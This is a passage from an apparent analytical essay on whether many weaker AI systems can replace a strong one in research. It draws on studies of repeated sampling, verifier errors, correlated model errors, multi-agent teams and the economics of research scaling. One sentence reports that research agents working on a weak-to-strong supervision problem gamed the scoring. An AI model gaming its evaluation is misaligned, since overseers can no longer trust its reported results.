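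Much weaker models improved by a larger factor. Gemma-2B, a very small model from Google, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems in one attempt and 7.1% in 10,000. Pythia-160M, which is even smaller, went from 0.27% to 57% on a mathematics test. But a problem on that test counted as solved if any attempt ended with the right final answer, so some of the 57% probably came from lucky guesses. It's harder to write a working program by luck, and none of the eight Pythia models solved any of the programming problems in 10,000 attempts.

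Because problems vary in difficulty, success across a whole test also grows more slowly than the basic formula suggests. Iyengar shows that the share of problems left unsolved can shrink only in proportion to N^(−α), where N is the number of attempts and α is smaller when the test has more near-impossible problems. If α is 1/2, each halving of the unsolved share takes four times as many attempts.

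### Small and large models at the same cost

A small model's attempts are cheaper, so a fair comparison uses the same budget for both models. In 2024, five attempts per bug from the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the bugs for $10.80 in total. One attempt per bug from Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51, and one from GPT-4o fixed 24% for $39.

*Large Language Monkeys* also compared two versions of Meta's Llama-3, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, at equal computing power instead of equal price. The small version solved more problems on three mathematics tests, but the large one almost always did better on the programming problems, which were harder for both. Iyengar found a similar pattern with the same models. On the programming problems, always using the strongest model came within one percentage point of the best possible plan. On one of the mathematics tests, the same rule fell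 about 12 points short, because a small budget was too small for even one attempt by the large model.

*Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) reports a similar result for school mathematics. A model with 3 billion parameters, sampled four times, scored 80%, within four points of GPT-4o-mini, at 43% lower cost. Sixteen samples did worse than eight. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) also reports diminishing returns from resampling the same step on abstract puzzles, and suggests that varying the candidates fed into that step would help more.

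Developers can plan for repeated sampling when they train a model. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) puts training and sampling into one compute budget and favours overtraining, which means training a smaller model on more data than would otherwise be worthwhile.

So small models seem to be good value on problems they already solve fairly often, and large models on problems that both usually fail to solve. Research problems are mostly of the second kind. Most of these models are old, though, and the boundary between the two kinds has certainly moved.

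### Wrong answers that pass the check

The 56% in the bug-fixing test is the share of bugs for which at least one attempt passed the tests. The same tests were used to choose and grade the fixes, so a wrong fix that passed would have counted as a success.

Let p be the share of attempts that are right, t the share of right answers that the verifier passes, and f the share of wrong answers that it passes. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

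$$\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}$$

In the earlier example, where 1% of answers are right and the verifier passes all of those and 5% of the wrong ones, this comes to about 17%, however many attempts the system makes. Iyengar also gives the chance of ending up with a right answer if the system picks at random from whatever has passed. In the same example:

| Attempts | At least one is right | The chosen answer is right |
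|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 8% |
| 100 | 63% | 17% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 17% |

Repeated sampling therefore makes this system 17 times as good as a single attempt, and then stops helping.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) looked for such a ceiling using real programming tasks that come with a few basic tests and a much more thorough set. Each model wrote many programs per task, and those that passed the basic tests were then run through the thorough ones. Of these, weaker models' programs failed more often. For some weaker models, even the programs that passed the basic tests were right less often than GPT-4o's first attempt, so no number of attempts would have let them catch up. When wrong programs that passed the basic tests also lost points, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and sometimes zero. Most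 of the effect came from tasks with poor basic tests, so better tests would raise the ceiling.

Iyengar reports that the basic tests passed 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs, but only 1.5% of those from Vicuna-7B, a much weaker model. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a weak model writes so many more wrong programs that they can still make up a larger share of what passes. But Iyengar's result means that a check good enough for today's models may not be good enough for better ones.

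AI judges err much more than 5% of the time. On one mathematics test, a randomly chosen judge from a panel of eight accepted 93% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones. If a model were right 1% of the time, fewer than 2% of the answers such a judge accepted would be right. Taking the majority of nine verdicts raised both acceptance rates slightly, so it didn't help. On graduate-level science questions, however, using nine verdicts added 4.8 points when there were 64 answers to choose from.

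*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) tries to build one good verifier by combining several weak ones. According to Iyengar, its combined score picked a right answer 86% to 93% of the time on the mathematics test, compared with about 81% for the judges. On the science questions it did so only about 43% of the time, which was worse than asking a single judge once. Weak verifiers can sometimes combine into a good one, but a user needs problems with known answers to check whether they have, and an open research question doesn't come with any.

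### When models make the same mistakes

Asking many models and taking the average or majority answer is another way to do without a reliable check. How much this helps depends on how similar their errors are. Suppose n estimates each have variance σ², and every pair has correlation r. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,[1+(n-1)r]}{n}$$

An average of m independent estimates has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent estimates that the n correlated ones are worth:

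$$m=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

As n grows, m approaches 1/r. If r is 0.2, ten estimates are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones, a hundred are equivalent to 4.8, and no number of estimates is equivalent to more than five.

Several studies have measured r for AI models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had models choose the better of two responses. *SynthAVE* (2026) used AI judges to check labels for online shopping, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasting errors.

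| Models | Source | Correlation of errors | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 judges (five small models, two prompts each) | Hossain and colleagues | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Hossain and colleagues | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 9 judges | Kohli | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 judges | *SynthAVE* | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| 3 forecasters | *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 0.77 | 1.2 |

Kohli's panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member alone was right 71.8% of the time. When all nine judges agreed, they were right in 91% of cases, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right in 99.99% of such cases. The *SynthAVE* panel, however, did beat each of its members. Human forecasters' errors are also correlated, but usually only at between 0.1 and 0.3, so a large crowd is worth between three and ten independent people. At the three AI models' correlation, a panel of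 any size would be worth at most 1.3 independent models.

Better models may be more alike. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors overlapped, even when different companies had built them. This counts against Singer and Garzino Demo's plan to get variety by using the leading developers' models.

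Weaker models can supply some of the missing variety. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to a panel of six leading ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8, and its majority vote improved from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a panel of only GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 scored 93.3%. The small models' votes were more independent, but also more often wrong.

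The limit of 1/r applies to averages, and roughly to votes, but not to searches in which one success is enough. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of them. Some of those answers must have been lucky guesses, since the questions were multiple choice, but a perfect verifier would still have put the group well ahead of its best member. Similarly, in Iyengar's data, 175 different agent systems together fixed all but 26 of 500 software bugs.

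Shared weaknesses still reduce what a search gains from a second model. Using both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on the mathematics test added 1.6 points, but would have added about 5 if their failures had been independent.

### How varied are AI ideas?

Research also needs ideas, and similarity between ideas is harder to measure. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) gave open-ended requests to 25 models and collected 50 answers from each. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight models on average, whereas they would all have come from one model if every model had its own style.

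Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found this work less convincing than it looked because it compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests. Any two answers to the same request will be more alike than answers to unrelated ones. Some extra similarity remained after they allowed for this. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, though they don't claim to have settled whether the hivemind is real.

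Other studies also find that prompts matter. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), a study of product ideas, giving the AI different personas and constraints increased variety, but using an agent that repeatedly made its ideas bolder greatly reduced it. People working without AI had the most varied ideas. *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (2025) found that research ideas became more varied with more agents and with more varied personas. This partly answers the earlier doubt about assigning roles to copies of one model, although only GPT-4 judged the ideas' quality.

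The most thorough test of whether variety improves research comes from Meta. Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, analysed 11,000 runs in which agents entered past machine learning competitions. They looked at the first five ideas in each run and recorded which type of model the agent planned to train. Their measure of variety was the entropy of these choices,

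$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

where p_i is the share of ideas that use type i. It is zero if every idea uses the same type, and about 2.3 if five types are equally common. Agents with more varied ideas won more medals, but they also tended to run on better models, so this alone doesn't show that variety helped.

The researchers therefore ran an experiment with a single model, DeepSeek R1, on 22 competitions. Their software normally prompted the agent for different ideas, starting with a simple one and ending with advanced ones. When it prompted for similar ideas instead, the first five ideas covered at most two types in 70% of competitions, up from 40%. The share of attempts that won a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points in one agent design and 8.4 in another.

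This is fairly good evidence that too little variety hurts, but weaker evidence that more variety than usual would help, since the experiment only reduced variety. The changed prompt also omitted the request for advanced ideas, which could explain part of the drop.

Variety doesn't seem to make up for a weak model. *FML-bench* (2025) found that, with the same underlying model, agents that explored more widely tended to get better results. When researchers kept the agent design and changed the model, variety no longer decided the outcome, and skills such as reasoning and coding mattered too. In *AgentIdeaBench* (2026), letting agents search the literature themselves made different models' ideas about equally varied, but it improved the quality of strong models' ideas and reduced that of weak models' ideas. An AI critic scored the ideas, and its judgements of originality were its least reliable.

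### What a reliable check costs

Repeated sampling therefore seems to work best where a machine can reject every wrong answer. Lean does this for proofs, so f is practically zero and the limit on accepted answers disappears. But a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question and judge whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

Writing a proof that Lean can check may also be harder than finding the proof. An OpenAI model's solution to one famous geometry problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had yet added to Lean's library.

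When an attempt doesn't come with a formal proof, experts have to check it. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe First Proof, a project in which thirty referees reviewed 39 AI submissions, with two or three for each submission. At two reports each, 10,000 attempts at one problem would need 20,000 reports. In laboratory science, each check may require an experiment, so better research taste would be worth far more there than extra copies of an AI system.

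### Sixty-eight open problems

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), published in September, introduced a test made of real research problems whose solutions can be checked reliably. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Paul Erdős's problems, chose 68 that were open in August. Each had to be interesting enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model had one attempt to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

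A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI, a research organisation, then gave Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets. Across all attempts it solved five problems, at a total cost of more than $220,000:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
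| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | |

Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two groups of members have the same sum. He thought the largest number in such a set had to grow with the size of the set at least as fast as the powers of two, up to a constant factor. Astra found a counterexample.

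Spending more helped only a little. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI's software counted its usage at about half the real price, and attempts that should have stopped at $300 ran to around $550. Adamczewski and Bloom say Astra also solved problem 1 in this first run, for $405, but they left it out of the score because it exceeded the budget. One attempt at each problem, at no more than about $570 per attempt, therefore produced three solutions, and the rest of the $220,000 added only two more.

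Astra failed to solve one of those two, problem 548, in a first run that cost more than $500, then solved it in another attempt for $363. Repeated attempts also seem to have produced different arguments. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think there are three among the six disproofs of problem 74 and three among the four proofs of problem 126.

The comparison with the other models is better evidence of ability. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten attempts, each time for less than $300. The other four models had $300 for each problem and failed on both. GPT-5.6 Sol's tokens cost about half as much as Astra's, so it could write about twice as much for the same money.

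Eight failures don't prove that the weaker models had no chance. If each attempt had a one-in-five chance of success, all eight would still fail 17% of the time. But a model that solved such a problem once in twenty attempts, at $300 each, would cost about $6,000 on average to do what Astra did for around $200.

There is some evidence that weaker models can do more than this test suggests. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes a claim that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable have both since proved one of the results OpenAI announced for Astra in August. If so, Astra's advantage there was partly that someone had tried it on the problem. But the other models attempted the problem after people knew that AI could solve it, and knowing that helps people decide where to spend effort.

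It's also too early to call the remaining problems impossible for Astra. If all 172 failed attempts had the same chance of success, that chance was probably below 2%. But Astra made only two to five attempts at each problem, and three failures on a problem are consistent with a chance of success as high as 60%.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tracks the problems, lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. So some problems that Astra had repeatedly failed to solve before September were solved by the end of October. Without knowing how many attempts OpenAI made and what they cost, nobody outside the company can tell how much of this progress came from a better system and how much from a bigger budget.

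## Can research be split among many agents?

In repeated sampling, every attempt covers the whole problem. Scientists in a laboratory instead divide a problem and build on each other's results, and AI agents could do the same. Economists have a standard formula for how much adding researchers increases research output, and researchers have recently begun to test teams of AI agents.

### Diminishing returns to researchers

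Most economic models of research assume that the speed of progress rises with the number of researchers raised to a power below one. This power is the λ in the growth equation that Ord discusses. At λ = 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast. The result depends heavily on λ:

| Increase in researchers | Speed at λ = 0.3 | Speed at λ = 0.5 | Speed at λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
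| 10 times | 2 times | 3.2 times | 5 times |
| 100 times | 4 times | 10 times | 25 times |
| 10,000 times | 16 times | 100 times | 630 times |

Speeding up existing researchers avoids the duplicated work and coordination that come with adding more. If everyone in a team works twice as fast, the team finishes in half the time, as long as it isn't held up waiting for experiments. At λ = 0.5, a laboratory would need four times as many people to get the same speedup.

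The formula also has the odd implication that enough researchers can make progress as fast as anyone likes, however small λ is. Suppose the engineers at a robot factory need a year to double its productivity. By the formula, at λ = 0.5, about 2.8 billion times as many engineers could do it in ten minutes. In reality, they would have to find possible improvements, make them and test them, probably several times over, and that can't happen in ten minutes with today's tools.

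### Trammell's ceiling

Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that the standard formula leaves out a difference between research and factory production. A company that doubles its workers, machines and land can make at least twice as many goods by doing the same thing twice. But if two research teams discover the same algorithm, they have achieved no more than one team would have. Extra researchers help only if somebody can divide the research into different useful tasks and combine the results.

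Trammell, who is head of economics at Epoch AI, calls whatever makes this possible "parallelization technology". It includes software that coordinates agents, and it would include a simulator that let the factory's engineers test many changes at once. In his model,

$$\text{effective research}=\min(\text{raw research effort},\ \text{parallelization technology})$$

If a laboratory runs a million agents but can coordinate only 10,000 of them, the other 990,000 add nothing. Trammell thinks that in the past a shortage of researchers usually held progress back more than a shortage of ways to use them. That could change once AI can do research on its own, because the number of AI researchers might then grow extremely fast. He describes three cases:

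- Parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort. The ceiling then makes no difference, and the usual models hold.
- It improves more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general. Progress still explodes, but more slowly.
- It improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may then raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

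A simple way to see the difference is to put a ceiling into Ord's equation. With a fixed stock of computers, AI labour normally rises in proportion to the efficiency of AI software, A. Suppose instead that the amount of labour a laboratory can use rises only in proportion to A^φ, where φ is below one. The growth rate of efficiency is then proportional to

$$A^{\lambda\varphi-\beta}$$

so growth accelerates if λφ is greater than β, and slows down if it is smaller. With invented values of λ = 0.5 and β = 0.3, a tenfold improvement in efficiency has these effects:

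| φ | Effect on the growth rate |
|---|---|
| 1 (no ceiling) | rises by 58% |
| 0.8 | rises by 26% |
| 0.6 | stays the same |
| 0.4 | falls by 21% |

Forecasters usually try to predict an explosion by checking whether AI algorithms have improved faster than the research effort behind them has grown. If the algorithms haven't, Trammell's model also predicts no explosion on a fixed stock of computers. If they have, he thinks forecasters still need to know how fast the ceiling rises, which researchers have barely studied.

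### Why there is a ceiling

Research can only be split so far, partly because of its serial depth, the number of steps that have to happen one after another. A training run consists of computations that have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once but don't make each one finish sooner. The laboratory also can't avoid the wait by trying every possible model at once, because a model with ten trillion parameters would have 2 to the power of ten trillion possible versions even if each parameter could only be 0 or 1.

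Computer scientists have a formula for this, Amdahl's law. If a share s of the work has to happen in sequence, n workers can speed it up by at most

$$\frac{1}{s+(1-s)/n}$$

If s is 5%, a hundred workers finish the job about 17 times as fast as one worker, and no number of workers can finish it more than 20 times as fast. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same reasoning to people who work with AI, and treats the novel part of a task as the part they can't hand over. It also mentions a counterpoint, Gustafson's law, which is that extra workers can take on a bigger problem instead of finishing the old one sooner. A laboratory with more agents could pursue more projects, even if no project ended earlier.

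Trammell's other reason is coordination. A million agents would have to make different plans, learn from each other's results and fit their work together. Brooks's law, from software engineering, holds that the effort spent on communication grows with the square of a team's size, since ten people form 45 pairs and a thousand form 499,500. Agents have some advantages, because new copies start with the same knowledge, without years of education, and can share code and records. Trammell expects these advantages to raise the limit a lot, but only once.

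Identical copies also have the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr, who disagreed about it. He expects that developers will eventually make AI teams more varied than human teams, because neural networks are easier to change than brains. Kohli and others measured correlated errors that support his description of current models, but there is no comparable evidence yet for his prediction.

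Trammell claims only that the ceiling might delay an explosion. His model concerns AI that can already do all of the research, so his agents aren't mediocre. A ceiling on the number of agents would be a bigger problem for mediocre ones. Suppose a strong researcher can do the work of a hundred weak agents, and a laboratory can coordinate at most 10,000 agents. The laboratory could replace a hundred strong researchers with weak agents, or 10,000 with agents as good as a strong researcher.

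*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a different ceiling, for the period when people still have to do some of the research. Let L be the amount of human labour and α the share of research tasks that AI can do. Let σ, which is below one, measure how easily extra work on some tasks makes up for too little work on others. With unlimited AI labour, research capacity can't exceed

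$$\frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

If AI can do 90% of the tasks, research capacity can grow to at most a hundred times that of people working alone when σ is 0.5, but only ten times when σ is zero. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, an economics paper, also gives a central role to the strength of such bottlenecks, the share of tasks AI does, and how productive AI is at them. This ceiling on capacity disappears when AI can do every task, whereas Trammell's remains.

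### Three imaginary companies

Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, argue that automating AI research would speed it up a great deal. They imagine three AI companies with the same total amount of computing power:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Time they have to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
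| Quality | nobody better than NormalCorp's median | the usual mix | everyone world-class |

NormalCorp is like a leading AI company in the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company after replacing its staff with 200,000 AI researchers, each working 50 times as fast as a person.

Greenblatt and Lifland think SlowCorp would make at most about a tenth of NormalCorp's progress. If so, they argue, AutomatedCorp should progress at least about ten times as fast as NormalCorp, because the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar to the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp. Their best guess is 20 times as fast.

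Numbers account for only part of this. AutomatedCorp has 50 times NormalCorp's workforce, while NormalCorp has only five times SlowCorp's, because Greenblatt and Lifland wanted to allow for diminishing returns. In effect, they assume a λ of 0.7 up to 4,000 workers and 0.3 beyond that, which gives nearly the same result for both steps:

$$5^{0.7}\approx3.1\qquad 50^{0.3}\approx3.2$$

So if the effects multiply, the extra workers make AutomatedCorp about three times as fast, and their speed and quality make it another three to six times as fast. At a λ of 0.3, a company that only added workers would need about 8.6 million as good as NormalCorp's to become ten times as fast, and even more if they were worse. The thought experiment therefore supports a fast AI takeoff much better than it supports substitution.

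The argument relies on the two steps being similar, and Greenblatt and Lifland discuss several reasons why they might not be. One is that having much less labour might slow research a lot, while having much more might not help much without more computing power. Similarly, a farmer with a hundred times less water would grow much less wheat, but a hundred times more water wouldn't help much without more land. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt this matters much. The computing power used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, which they take as evidence that labour and computing power can stay in balance beyond a narrow range.

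They also imagine aliens who work 50 times more slowly than people and have only researchers of median human quality. A human AI company would be to the aliens what AutomatedCorp is to us. Anyone who thinks AutomatedCorp's extra labour would barely help needs to explain why the benefits of more labour run out at about the level humans have reached. This is a good reply to someone with no particular evidence about AI research, but it doesn't help against someone who can point to a specific bottleneck, such as the length of a training run. A month-long run would seem to AutomatedCorp's workers to last more than four years.

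Greenblatt and Lifland also assume that developers have solved the problem of copies thinking alike, which Trammell calls a severe limitation of current models. But even if extra copies added nothing, AutomatedCorp would still be three to six times as fast as NormalCorp on their figures, because its workers are faster and better.

### What AI researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five researchers who worked, or had worked, at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that their company had 30 AI copies of each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, for a total of 900 times as much labour. The researchers thought AI progress might then be 2 to 20 times as fast. If all the extra labour had the same effect as extra people, λ would be between 0.1 and 0.44.

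Most of them thought computing power for experiments would become the main bottleneck. One said their company already had a backlog of experiments. Abundant labour would help most with small experiments, since much of their cost is in writing the code. But some methods work only on large models. Training on human feedback, for example, might not improve GPT-2 even though it works well on GPT-4.

The researchers disagreed about how much more a laboratory could learn from the same computers. Some thought people already choose experiments well, while others thought a few experiments are far more valuable than the rest and that AI could find more of them. Finding them would require good research taste, which the copies in this scenario have because they are as skilled as the employees they replace. Many mediocre systems would provide more labour but might waste the scarce computing power on worse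 experiments.

The sample was only five people, whom the interviewers found through their own contacts. The interviews were in March 2024, before reasoning models or useful research agents existed. But Greenblatt and Lifland's estimate of 20 times is at the top of the same range, even though their scenario adds more labour and better workers.

### Teams on six kinds of task

In one of the largest experiments on teams of agents, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

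- Independent: the agents work separately, and the system joins their answers together without checking them.
- Centralized: a lead agent hands out the work and combines the results.
- Decentralized: the agents discuss the task with each other until they agree.
- Hybrid: a lead agent directs the work, but the others can also talk to each other.

The team, mostly from Google, used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With six sets of tasks, this made 260 combinations (one model was no longer available for two of the sets). The average success rates were:

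| Tasks | One agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% (centralized) | 55% |
| Finding information online | 32% | 35% (decentralized) | 21% |
| Office work | 63% | 66% (decentralized) | 56% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | 51% (hybrid) | 44% |
| Working from a command line | 34% | 35% (independent) | 28% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 35% (hybrid) | 17% |

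Financial analysis suits a team because one agent can read the news about a company while another reads its official filings and a third looks at its operations. But in the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and made the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the supplies, which every agent could already see.

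Overall, teams did almost exactly as well as single agents on average. Research includes both kinds of work, since a literature search divides as easily as financial analysis, while a chain of experiments is more like the Minecraft tasks. If these results carry over to research, teams should help with some parts of a project and hinder others.

Kim, Gu and colleagues say they gave single agents and teams equal compute by matching total steps and reasoning tokens. Their own figures make this doubtful. Hybrid teams and single agents had nearly the same overall success rate, but single agents had five times as many successes per thousand tokens, which suggests that hybrid teams used about five times as many tokens. If teams did get more compute, their losses on the Minecraft tasks look even worse and their gains in finance less impressive. The average budget was also only 4,800 tokens per task,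 which is tiny for research, so a team may run out of tokens before its members have both discussed the problem and reasoned through it.

The researchers also report, on thin evidence, that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. If this is right, it is encouraging for replacing one capable scientist with many weaker systems, because teams would help most where the individual agent is weak. But the result that directly measures this effect is no longer statistically significant when the researchers allow for having only six sets of tasks. Office work is also an exception, since decentralized teams did slightly better than a single agent that already succeeded 63% of the time.

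Independent teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a summary of an earlier version of the study, say that these teams amplified errors 17.2 times, but according to the full paper, that number is an estimate of extra work based on the agents' records. After the researchers added two more sets of tasks, the formula for predicting success explained 37% of the variation instead of 51%. It still picks the best kind of team for 87% of new combinations.

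In a smaller test of team size, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents and worse with nine. Among teams with a lead agent, those that mixed strong and weak models scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than those made up only of the strong model.

### From one agent to eight

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at team size in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*. They had one to eight copies of the same model discuss a question for three rounds. Each copy had its own personality and expertise, and before replying it read everything the others had written. They used two small models (7 and 8 billion parameters) and two large ones (70 and 72 billion).

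The small models only got worse as the team grew, while the large ones usually improved at first and then declined. On one abstract algebra test, the large model Qwen2.5-72B got 61% of questions right with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight. Long discussions sometimes filled up with apologies and praise. On hard mathematics problems, a single agent that reasoned step by step did much better than a team.

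Larger teams in this comparison did worse despite using much more compute. Each agent reads what all the others have written, so the number of tokens grows with the square of the team's size. To check whether the agents were struggling with long texts, Li and colleagues added meaningless filler so that every team read the same amount. Performance still rose and then fell with team size, as in the algebra figures above.

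The exact best size isn't reliable, though. Each subject had only 17 questions, which the researchers ran three times, so the drop from 73% to 65% is four answers out of 51. The models are also old, and the agents had no tools, no lead agent and no way to check an answer. The result is evidence against the idea that weak models can reach a strong model's answer by discussing the question, but it is little evidence about teams that divide the work.

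### When a small team matches a larger model

A more favorable result for substitution comes from Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*. Their team had a lead agent with 8 billion parameters and three assistants, which searched the web, ran code and read files. They compared it with a single model from the same family that was four times as large and could use the same tools directly. In this version, only the lead agent and the single large model wrote out their reasoning:

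| Test | Small team | Large single model |
|---|---|---|
| General tasks with tools | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| Competition mathematics | 55.0% | 45.0% |
| Graduate-level science | 58.6% | 60.1% |
| Questions that need several searches | 14.0% | 15.0% |
| Very hard expert questions | 4.0% | 6.5% |

The team beat the large model by a clear margin only in mathematics. When its assistants also wrote out their reasoning, the team scored 24.8% on the general tasks, slightly higher than the large model.

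Żywot and colleagues measured tokens and time but didn't equalize them. The difference probably favored the large model, since each of its tokens takes about four times as much compute to produce. With reasoning switched off, the small team took 8 seconds per question and the large model took 33. The team came close to a model four times its size while using less compute, which is evidence that several weaker systems can substitute for a stronger one. However, the gap in ability between these two models is much smaller than the gap between an ordinary adult and a scientist.

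It's less clear that teamwork was the reason. The lead agent kept a short, organized summary of its progress, while the single models had to reread their whole history at every step. A single small model with the same summary might have done nearly as well, but the researchers didn't test one.

The assistants' ability hardly mattered when the lead agent reasoned. Replacing them with models of 1.7 billion or 32 billion parameters left the score on the general tasks at 23% to 24%. But in Kim, Gu and colleagues' web searches, strong assistants helped more than a strong lead agent did. Żywot's assistants may have had easier jobs, such as running one search or one piece of code. If so, weak agents can replace strong ones wherever someone capable has already broken the work into simple pieces, as in the Towers of Hanoi experiment.

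### Nine agents on an open problem

None of those experiments involved open-ended research. Wen and colleagues, whose agents worked on training a strong model with a weaker one's supervision, used nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each worked separately but could read the others' findings and copy their code. The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the weak teacher and the same strong model trained on correct answers:

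$$\frac{\text{student's score}-\text{weak teacher's score}}{\text{score with correct answers}-\text{weak teacher's score}}$$

A score of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a total of 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

The agents also found ways to game the scoring, so results on new data are more informative. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming, while another worked on mathematics but failed on programming. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on a full-sized commercial model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic reports better results in an August 2026 follow-up on preventing failures such as deception, where the agents' best method beat ideas from experienced researchers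 and still worked on a model 4.5 times as large.

Wen and colleagues didn't compare their team of agents with a single agent given the same 800 hours, so we can't tell from their main result whether dividing the work helped. Their comparison with people was also unequal, because the agents spent far more time and could invent new methods.

A more useful comparison is between two teams of nine agents. The researchers gave each agent in one team a different, vaguely described direction to explore, and gave the other team none. The team with directions improved faster and finished with a higher score. The agents in the other team soon settled on a few approaches, such as having a model learn from its own answers. This fits Trammell's point that copies share the same biases, and it suggests that assigning different directions, which takes very little effort, can partly correct for them.

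But people had supplied the research directions. When the researchers had Claude write many specific ideas in advance, many of those ideas again involved models learning from their own answers, and the results were much worse. Dividing up the research may therefore have been one of the steps that needed a capable scientist. Wen and colleagues are less sure that research taste matters, and suggest that trying enough different directions might substitute for it. That seems plausible for their problem, where each training run took less than two hours and a computer scored the result.

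They also suggest that thousands of agents could do months of human research in hours. Each of their nine agents worked for about 89 hours, long enough for more than forty training runs, each planned after the last had finished. Thousands of agents could do far more runs in an afternoon, but each agent would have time for only a few in sequence. Whether they would still reach 0.97 depends on how much the best methods relied on earlier results. Trammell proposes measuring this directly, by giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

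## Weak and strong models on the same research problem

Trammell's experiment would vary the number of agents, while several studies in 2026 varied the quality of the model. Researchers gave weaker and stronger models the same open-ended problem, along with thousands of dollars or several days on expensive chips, and measured how much progress each one made. Most of the studies used a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun.

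### The NanoGPT speedrun

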